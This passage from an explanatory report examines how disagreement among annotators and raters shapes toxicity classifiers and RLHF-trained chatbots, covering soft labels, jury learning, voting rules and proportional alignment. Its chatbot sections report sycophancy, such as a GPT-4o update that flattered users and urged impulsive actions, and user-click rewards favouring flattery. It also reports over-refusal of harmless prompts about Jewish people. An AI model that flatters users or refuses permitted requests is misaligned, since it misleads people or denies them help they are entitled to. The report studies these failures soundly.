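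The annotators were also less inclined to report a text if they imagined that someone from their own community had written it, except in the case of the b-word. A single label per text therefore can't be right for both insiders and outsiders, whoever supplies it. Perspective API bases its scores only on the words. For texts containing the n-word, its scores were on average 0.14 away from the share of annotators who would report an outsider for writing them, but 0.42 away from the share who would report a Black author. It gave none of those texts a score below 0.40.

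### Soft labels and separate outputs

Developers can also keep the disagreement in the training data. A soft label stores how the annotators split instead of who won. Suppose two annotators call a post hate speech and one calls it offensive. Listing the options as hate speech, offensive and normal, the majority label is (1, 0, 0) and the soft label is (0.67, 0.33, 0). During training, the model tries to minimise

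loss = −Σ qₖ log pₖ

where qₖ is the label's value for option *k* and pₖ is the probability that the model gives to that option. The loss is lowest when the two match. A majority label therefore pushes the model towards certainty, while a soft label pushes it towards reproducing the split.

A soft label records how many annotators disagreed but not which ones. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues developed an alternative model with a separate output for each annotator. The main layers are shared and process the text once, then a small final layer for each annotator predicts that person's label. Each annotator's judgments adjust the shared layers and that annotator's final layer, but not the final layers of other annotators.

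*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, published in June 2026, tested both methods on HateXplain, which has three annotators per post. It compared three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The last row of the table covers posts that all three annotators labelled either hate speech or offensive, but without agreeing on which.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
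|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on posts where annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts labelled "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hate speech or offensive | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Neither method recovered the lost accuracy, and separate outputs made it worse. What improved was calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The model with separate outputs was much less sure of itself when it was wrong, which makes it easier to pick out posts for a person to check. (Confidence on errors is only part of calibration, but it is an important part for a moderator.)

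The paper concludes that the remedy has to come earlier, in how researchers collect the labels. That may be right, but the drop in accuracy is weaker evidence for it than it seems. On a disputed post, "accurate" just means agreeing with two annotators against one. Suppose a share *p* of all possible annotators would call a post hate speech and the rest would call it offensive. If three random annotators split two to one, the probability that the two said "hate speech" is

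3p²(1 − p) / [3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²] = p

If 60% of people would call a disputed post hate speech, a model that always gives the more popular answer will be scored as right on 60% of such posts. A model that scores 58% could be almost as good as possible or quite bad. The test can't show which, or whether the two annotators in the majority were right and the third was wrong.

The paper has better evidence that the disagreements were real. HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their choice. Where one annotator chose hate speech and another chose offensive, their highlights overlapped by at least half in 58.2% of the pairs, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators had apparently noticed the same thing but disagreed about whether it counted as hate speech.

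Models with a separate output for each annotator have done better elsewhere. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested one on 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network, and combined its predictions by majority vote. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of posts deserving a flag that got one, was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Training took about 22 minutes, compared with 20 for the majority-label model.

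The amount of data per annotator may explain the different results. The Gab dataset had 18 annotators, who labelled about 4,800 posts each on average. In the HateXplain test, the model had outputs for 106 annotators, some of whom had labelled as few as 50 training posts. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried their method on a dataset about emotions, it beat majority labels on only two of six emotions. After they dropped annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer, it beat majority labels on four, though the margins were small.

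Grouping similar annotators is a compromise between using majority labels and training one output per annotator. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree and trains one output per cluster, so each output has more examples to learn from than a single annotator would provide. This outperformed both alternatives on several datasets, and it needs no information about annotators' race or sexuality. But a small minority whose members disagree among themselves might not form a cluster.

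However well the separate outputs work, someone still has to combine them into a decision. The HateXplain test averaged them, which lets the majority decide again, as *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* acknowledges. Even if a model perfectly predicted how every member of the example community would judge post A, the coded threat, the average would be the same 36% that a headcount gives, and the threat would stay up.

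The individual predictions are still useful because they show where people would disagree. On the Gab posts, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured how evenly the predicted labels split, on a scale from 0 for unanimity to 0.25 for an even split. The average was 0.049 when the model's combined prediction matched the majority label and 0.170 when it didn't. A platform could use this measure to find the borderline cases that Blackburn and Kwak wanted to leave to people.

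### Choosing whose predictions count

Gordon and colleagues propose replacing the average with a deliberate choice. Their method, jury learning, begins with a model that predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The model combines the text, the annotator's recorded groups (such as gender, race and politics) and a set of numbers that capture how that annotator differs from other members of those groups. It works much like a film recommender, except that nobody has rated the new comment yet.

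The developer then describes who should fill the twelve jury seats, for example four Black women, four White men and four people of any background. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each and takes the median jury's result as the verdict. It also reports how many juries would have decided otherwise, and can find the smallest change to the seats that would reverse the verdict.

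The model's predictions for individual annotators were off by an average of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. The gain was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given people's groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from the individual histories. That is a good reason not to treat one imagined "Black view" or "women's view" as the view of a whole group.

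Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as they would have had if they matched the makeup of the dataset's annotators. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the annotators. The moderators' choices don't account for all of these changes. The jury model predicted ratings better than the ordinary classifier even when the annotators were the same, so it would have reversed some decisions whoever sat on the jury. Gordon and colleagues didn't test whether the new decisions were better.

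The jurors' votes are predictions of how real annotators would rate a comment they never see, and most of those annotators had rated only 20 comments. Chen and Lee used the same general approach to fill in missing judgments, and their model halved the differences between groups on the most toxic comments. They tried six alternative designs, and none solved this problem. A simulated jury may therefore be more uniform than a real one, especially where the differences matter most. A new coded threat is an even harder case, because if no annotator from the minority has ever rated anything like it, the simulated minority jurors may not recognise it either.

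### Posts A and B before a jury

Suppose the predictions are perfect and the jury votes to remove a post if more than half its members disapprove. As before, 30% of the majority and 90% of the minority disapprove of post A, and these figures are reversed for post B. The table shows the average share of jurors who would disapprove.

| Twelve jurors | Post A, coded threat | Post B, peaceful opinion |
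|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the whole community | 36%, keep | 84%, remove |
| Six majority, six minority | 60%, remove | 60%, remove |
| Three majority, nine minority | 75%, remove | 45%, keep |

Gordon and colleagues suggest choosing the jury based on the comment. In their example, six seats are fixed, and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". If the community reserves half the seats for the targeted group, post A gets six minority jurors. About 70% of such juries would vote to remove it, compared with about 10% of juries drawn from the whole community. This is an improvement, and the majority's posts on other subjects would still get an ordinary jury.

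Weighting a jury towards the group a post targets helps catch missed harm but does little about over-restriction. Post B attacks nobody, so there is no targeted group to give seats to, and the ordinary jury removes it. Saving B would take a different principle, such as reserving seats for the group whose speech is at stake. With these numbers, the minority would need eight of the twelve seats to produce a tie, which keeps the post.

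Disagreement within the minority can also undo the benefit for post A. If only 60% of minority members recognised the threat, a jury of six minority and six majority members would have a 45% disapproval rate, and the post would stay up.

Much depends on who counts as the target. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, make this choice explicit by giving each group a weight for judging content about each other group:

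score = Σ π(a, t) × P(toxic | text, a, t), summed over every annotator group *a*

Here *t* is the targeted group and the weights π(a, t) add up to 1. Equal weights treat all groups alike. In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues gave the targeted group a weight of 1 and all other groups 0. They needed to know only which groups annotators belonged to, which is less intrusive than modelling each person.

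When human annotators had identified the target of each post, the average F1 score across four racial groups was 0.65. When software had to detect the target, as it would on most platforms, the score fell to 0.59. The rival methods lost about as much, so the new one stayed ahead. But the average doesn't show how a wrong guess affects a single post. If the software misses the coded language in post A and finds no target, the minority's judgment gets no extra weight, even though the post called for it.

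The outcome for post B depends even more on how the target is defined. Gupta and colleagues count a group as the target if a post mentions or implicates it. Suppose post B defends the minority's way of life. If software detects the mention of the minority, the minority decides, and the post stays up because only 30% of them disapprove. If the majority persuades the platform that the post insults its values, the majority becomes the target, and its 90% disapproval removes the post. The same formula applies in both cases. It was never meant only for minorities, and in the experiments White annotators alone decided on posts about White people.

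Gordon and colleagues leave the choice of jury to whoever runs the classifier. They recognise that an operator could leave out a relevant group or pick racist jurors. A company could also blame the jury for decisions that the company itself had arranged. They want operators to publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try other combinations of jurors. They compare the debate this would allow to a *Batson* challenge, in which a party in a US court can object that the other side is excluding jurors on impermissible grounds such as race.

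Publishing the composition shows which groups have seats, but assigning seats by group requires a record of each annotator's groups. Race, politics and especially sexual orientation are sensitive, and Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might be able to recover them. The annotators at greatest risk from a leak would often be those the method most needs, because small groups have few people to fill their seats. In the moderators' study, some seats stayed empty because the dataset's more than 17,000 annotators included too few people with the requested combination of identities.

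## Rater preferences and thumbs-down in chatbot training

Unlike a toxicity classifier, which sorts text written by others, a chatbot writes its own, so the reactions developers train it on affect which answers users ever see. Most chatbot developers have used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If 90% of raters prefer one answer and 10% prefer another, RLHF can produce a chatbot that almost never gives the second answer.

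### From a comparison to an answer

Before RLHF, developers teach a language model to answer questions by training it to predict large amounts of text and then to imitate example answers. The second stage is called supervised fine-tuning. In RLHF, a rater reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The rater may like an answer because it is more accurate, less harmful or closer to the rater's own politics, but the dataset records only the choice.

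Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, set out the usual recipe. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(a rater prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Here r(x) and r(y) are the scores of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between them. The predicted split between raters is even when the scores are equal and becomes more lopsided as the gap widens. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

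The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a restraint, the chatbot could drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore maximise

average reward − b × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the new and starting models give to the same answers. In the ideal case, the result is

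new probability of x ∝ starting probability of x × e^(r(x) / b)

where b sets how closely the chatbot stays to its starting point. A small b lets the reward dominate.

Suppose 90% of raters prefer x to y. The odds are 9 to 1, so the reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model's odds are 9^(1/b) to 1. With b = 1, the odds are 9 to 1, the same as among the raters. With b = 0.1, they are 9^10 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The dataset still contains the minority's preference, and the reward model has estimated its share correctly, but users will practically never see y.

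Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose b between 0.01 and 0.1, so the extreme case is realistic, and even a slim majority gains a lot.

| Raters who prefer x | Reward gap | Odds of x at b = 1 | Odds of x at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | about 1 million to 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | about 3.5 billion to 1 |

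This is often what a developer wants. If the 10% picked a wrong answer by mistake, users don't need to see it. Raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and Slocum and colleagues cite research that attributes much of this disagreement to random error. But the formula treats a careless click and a sincere minority opinion the same way.

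In the example community, 84% disapproved of the peaceful opinion and 36% of the coded threat. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the opinion, and raters choose between a dismissive answer and a fair explanation along the same lines, 84 to 16. With b = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the chatbot dismisses the opinion about 16 million times for each time it explains it. If raters also choose 64 to 36 in favour of an answer that repeats the coded threat, the chatbot repeats it about 315 times for each time it doesn't. (If the raters form separate groups, the reward model's scores also follow a voting rule called the Borda count.)

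A chatbot's answers after training also depend on the starting model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes "preference collapse", in which a chatbot discards a minority opinion because the starting model almost never expressed it. If the starting model gives answer x 99% of the time and raters split evenly, there is no reward gap, so the trained model also gives x 99% of the time, whatever the value of b.

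Real training only approximates the formula, since reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and the chatbot never exactly reaches the ideal result. But the loss of variety still occurs in practice. Slocum and colleagues trained a small model on HH-RLHF with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model but has the same ideal result. When they asked it for stories about a doctor and a relative, it often reused the doctor's name and the family relationship.

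Their remedy divides the penalty in two, so developers can control variety separately from closeness to the starting model. In theory, one setting makes the chatbot reproduce the split in raters' preferences, apart from any bias in the starting model. In their experiments, quality declined as variety increased, and the best results came from a compromise.

### Who the raters are

The training step exaggerates any majority in the ratings, so it matters how much that majority depends on who the raters were. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge AI-generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, has ratings from 637 people in 30 groups, each combining a gender, one of three generations and one of five ethnicities. It covers 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the resulting image, and people from 20 to 30 of the groups rated each pair.

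When raters scored how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, the largest gap between ethnic groups. Age made little difference. When raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image, these probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53, respectively.

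These differences are modest and leave much of the disagreement unexplained. Agreement among all raters was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, the make-up of a small panel could change some verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias and stereotypes category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that the other panels would probably have passed.

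Raters trained in a safety policy also judged the images and called 24% of them unsafe. They did not flag many of the bias-category images that the diverse raters flagged, which Rastogi and colleagues see as a possible blind spot. The diverse raters could also have been too restrictive, because the comparison used the higher of each person's two scores, and an image could therefore count as harmful if raters expected it to upset somebody else. Nobody recorded the trained raters' backgrounds, so the effect of their training cannot be separated from the effect of their own experience.

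DIVE probably overstates how much raters disagree about ordinary material, because the researchers deliberately favoured images that had already divided people. The ratings are of images, and the researchers did not use them to train an image generator or chatbot.

Another problem is that raters who have to pick one answer can't say that both are fine. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Hidden Consensus*, a small study in Malaysia. They asked 20 participants whether each of three chatbot answers to a prompt was acceptable. The prompts covered subjects such as religion, labour and national language, and three participants judged the answers to each prompt.

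On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers each won approval from at least two participants. Chua and colleagues argue that RLHF would keep one and discard the others. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which some people would give as 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others as 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. On one of the study's own prompts, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

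Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-supported answers. The observed 79% therefore isn't evidence that participants agreed on particular answers, although some of their written reasons were coherent.

The study is better evidence about the format of the question. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer, which a forced choice would have hidden. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so they couldn't show what happens to the extra answers. If raters who like both answers pick each equally often, the reward gap is zero and the model can keep producing both. If a slight preference for a familiar tone makes the split 60 to 40, the less popular answer nearly disappears at b = 0.1.

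### Thumbs from the person who asked

Paid raters usually follow instructions, while users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down when they choose. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that was trained partly on those user ratings. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy.

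OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The other changes affected the model's memory and its use of fresher data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed.

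The checks before release didn't catch the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new version. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so a model trained to get thumbs-up was likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over these doubts and later admitted this was "the wrong call". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from OpenAI, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

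*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared answers for how engaging they were. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or continue the conversation.

In a small study, the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation agreed well with the annotators' preferences. But the team concluded that predictions of user behaviour were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

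- Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question and to press it after the final answer, so the prediction favoured long answers over questions.
- They often pressed it at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and goodbyes, so the prediction rewarded flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative clicks differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could predict clicks by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the answer.
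- The prediction relied too heavily on the mood of earlier messages.

Meta still used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation to help rank candidate answers for later training. This is a weaker use of the predictions because the chatbot learns from a fixed set of selected answers and can't keep adjusting its behaviour to exploit flaws in the predictions.

Both companies had found that approval is a poor substitute for quality. Their reports are only indirect evidence about minority views, because neither company disclosed whose clicks counted or how the results differed between groups. Unlike a downvote on a post, a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer comes from the person who asked the question, so someone with an unpopular opinion can push the chatbot towards agreeing with it. This feedback may protect a legitimate minority view in a private conversation,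 but it will equally encourage a harmful belief. Raters who judge answers to other people's prompts are more likely to favour whatever most raters believe.

### The dispute over preference data

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an influential analysis of HH-RLHF that found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Three papers from 2026 test this explanation in different ways, with conflicting results.

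Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes a chatbot more sycophantic. When a user states a false belief, RLHF in the ideal case makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(r/b) is higher for the starting model's agreeing answers than for its correcting ones. Here r is an answer's reward score, and b sets how strongly training penalises departures from the starting model. A modest bias in the reward is enough, as long as the starting model sometimes agrees. Suppose it agrees 5% of the time and each agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than any correction. With b = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e⁵, or about 148, and the chatbot then agrees 89% of the time.

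To see how often the reward favours agreeing with users over correcting them, researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made the chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest.

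In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a language model to grade how much answers agreed with users in three datasets of human preferences. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

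The datasets differed most over mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. The preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the answer that agreed less. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as in Chatbot Arena. But the overall figures don't follow the same order, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

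Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach chatbots to flatter. That seems fair, but a weak preference in the data can still have a strong effect on the chatbot. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers about 59% of the time. If a reward model attributed that preference to agreement alone, training with a KL penalty weight of b = 0.1 would turn it into odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the agreeable answer. A real reward model also learns when agreement is inappropriate, though perhaps imperfectly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that it could learn to favour agreement from users who were right to reward it in general.

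The strongest challenge to the usual explanation, that preference training makes models sycophantic, comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, agreement with users' opinions rose most at a later stage, during training on tasks with checkable answers.

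Yang and colleagues suggest that the developers who choose the example answers may bear more responsibility than the people who rate them. Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. However, many of the fine-tuning examples came from other AI models that had already undergone preference training, so Yang and colleagues can't rule out that human preferences entered the data that way. The models they studied are also much smaller than leading chatbots.

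These results are compatible. Preference training can amplify sycophancy when the reward favours agreement, but in these open models it often didn't, and much of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. A developer who replaced every rater would still have to check the example answers.

### Written principles and AI judges

Companies can reduce their dependence on raters by writing down what counts as harm, and OpenAI and Meta largely set that standard themselves. OpenAI said in 2025 that it starts with the principles in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models how to apply them. It also ran separate safety tests that could block a release. Meta's character models inherited their safety standards from Llama 3.1, an earlier Meta model. Automated classifiers checked messages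 against safety rules, and a new version had to pass automated tests and withstand deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.

Raters were still involved. Meta trained the character models partly on comparisons collected for safety, and OpenAI didn't publish how much weight each of its reward signals received. Both accounts describe models from 2024 and 2025. They show that written standards were central by then, but not how far the leading laboratories had replaced human reactions by the end of 2026.

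In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers against written principles, and its choices replace human judgments of harm. Shapira and colleagues think their results support such methods, since a reward based on explicit rules need not inherit raters' biases. The principles still need careful wording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, then trained a small model on its scores. The small model endorsed users inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised a value than when they suppressed it. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

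An AI judge may also be poor at representing people who disagree with the majority. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small language model to rate the DIVE images as a member of each group would. On average, its scores correlated at only 0.23 with that group's real ratings, up from 0.02 when they gave it no demographic information. Larger models might do better, but a developer would need ratings from real members of each group to find out.

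Safety training can also restrict the people it is meant to protect. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models and found that Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a harmless message from someone proud to be Jewish. A later version, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people in one test. The audit doesn't trace these refusals to raters, written rules or any other part of training. But it suggests that safety doesn't require them, because models that refused more harmless requests were no less likely to comply with harmful ones. On another test, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size, refused 0.8% and complied with 0.2%.

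## Voting rules for training on people who disagree

A reward model gives every answer a single score, even when its raters disagree, so training has to combine their preferences into one ranking. A procedure that does this is a voting rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that developers often adopt one without meaning to, because the error that training minimises determines how the preferences combine.

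### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard reward learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer an answer to another one, averaged over all the other answers. In an election, candidates get the same ranking if each receives one point every time a voter places a rival lower.

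The proof works because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answers that won most often get the highest scores. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green.

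| Colour | People who prefer it to red | People who prefer it to blue | People who prefer it to green | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. The prediction is wrong because the model gives each colour a single score, and red's score also has to fit its 5–0 win over green. With b = 0.1 and equal starting odds, as in the previous section, the chatbot would answer "red" about 21 times for each "blue".

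RLHF therefore follows the majority when there are only two answers, as in the earlier 90-to-10 example, but may not when there are three or more, because the result can then depend on answers that nobody wants. If green is not an option, blue beats red 3 to 2. Adding green makes red the winner, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

Red wins only because the three blue supporters rank it second. If they ranked it last, blue would win with 6 points, ahead of green with 5 and red with 4. So a minority's favourite can win under the Borda count if the majority finds it tolerable. Most of the majority detest the peaceful opinion in the running example, so the Borda count would do little to protect it.

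Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the two red supporters actually rank blue second. Blue wins by 8 points to 7 if they answer honestly, but if they pretend to prefer green to blue, the result is the table above and red wins.

### How much people care

Comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information reduces the benefit to 80 users by one point each and increases it for the other 20 by ten points each. The total benefit rises by 120 points, but 80 of the 100 users would still choose the answer that leaves the information out.

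The researchers prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone. Reward learning does rank them correctly when the differences between people look like random noise of the same kind for every answer. Information about the Pell Grant doesn't meet this condition because the people who need it benefit far more than others lose. The coded threat is similar, since most of the majority hardly notice it while its targets have a lot to lose.

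Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that the loss can be severe even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* is more favourable to RLHF, finding that RLHF comes close to the best possible average usefulness if the answers in the training data follow the same distribution as the model's outputs before RLHF. This is a good reason not to expect RLHF to fail whenever people disagree, though a small group can still do badly when the average is high.

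### When reward learning follows majorities

A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote. Blue is one, because it beats both red and green by 3 to 2. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that reward learning ranks a Condorcet winner first if the data contain only one verdict for each pair of answers. Developers can ensure there is only one verdict by having one person label each pair, which is common, or by taking a majority vote among several people before training.

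If all five people vote on each pair of colours, blue beats two rivals, red beats one and green beats none. The Copeland rule ranks answers by the number of rivals they beat, so blue wins, but the training data no longer show that two people preferred red.

When only one person labels each pair, the "majority" in the theorem is that person's choice. If a developer draws one of the five at random for each pair, red beats both rivals 40% of the time and blue 36%. In the remaining 24%, each colour beats one other, so there is no winner. A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts, which combines different people's labels again. The theorem therefore applies to majorities in the labels, which may differ from majorities in the population.

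### Maximal lotteries and random choice

A chatbot can give different answers on different occasions, so a voting rule can assign probabilities instead of picking one winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a maximal lottery, which is a set of probabilities π that satisfies

Σ π(a) × π′(b) × [N(a, b) − N(b, a)] ≥ 0, summed over all answers *a* and *b*

for every alternative set of probabilities π′. N(a, b) is the number of people who prefer *a* to *b*. In other words, if one chatbot draws its answers from π and another draws from π′, people will on average prefer the first chatbot's answers at least as often as the second's.

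For the five people, the maximal lottery always picks blue, so the minority's choice has no chance. The lottery spreads its probability over several answers only when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an answer that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Suppose three people rank the colours red > blue > green, green > red > blue, and blue > green > red. Then red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by 2 to 1, and the maximal lottery gives each colour a one-third chance. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that one must exist whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

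Developers can approximate a maximal lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to write answers that people prefer to those of any competing chatbot. In controlled experiments by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, the method followed majorities more reliably than standard RLHF. That is an advantage if the majority should win, but the two red supporters would have been better off with the Borda count.

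Another option is to pick a person at random each time and give that person's favourite answer. This gives blue 60% of the time and red 40%, matching the size of each group. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a developer who has only the totals from pairwise comparisons can't always tell how many people like each option best. Suppose half a population ranks three colours red, green, blue and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every comparison splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked them green, red, blue and the other half ranked them in reverse. The developer can't tell these populations apart from the totals, even though green is nobody's favourite in the first and half the people's favourite in the second. Asking people for their favourite would solve this for three colours, but nobody can read every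 answer a chatbot might write.

### Population-proportional alignment

Kim and colleagues propose a method that gets close to proportional shares using only the totals. For each answer *y*, it calculates

u(y) = the smallest share of people who prefer *y* to any single rival

Everyone whose favourite is *y* prefers it to every rival, so the group of people who like *y* best can't be larger than u(y). The chatbot then gives each answer with probability

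π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all answers)

For the five people, u is 0.4 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0 for green. These values already add up to 1, so the chatbot answers "red" 40% of the time and "blue" 60%, as random choice would.

The method guarantees each answer at least its supporters' share of the population divided by the sum of the u values. In the populations where every comparison splits evenly, each colour has a u of 0.5 and the sum is 1.5, so a colour that half the people like best is guaranteed at least a third. The method also limits the benefit of misreporting. In the five-person example, the red supporters can't raise red above 40%, whatever they say about blue and green. A developer doesn't need to know which groups exist or who made each comparison to use the method.

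In an experiment with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred the method's recommendation to a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. But the method gave every film a probability equal to at least 49% of the share of people who liked it best, while RLHF gave at least one group's favourite zero probability. Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can both guarantee such shares and always choose a Condorcet winner. They therefore include a setting that lets developers move gradually from proportional shares towards choosing one winner.

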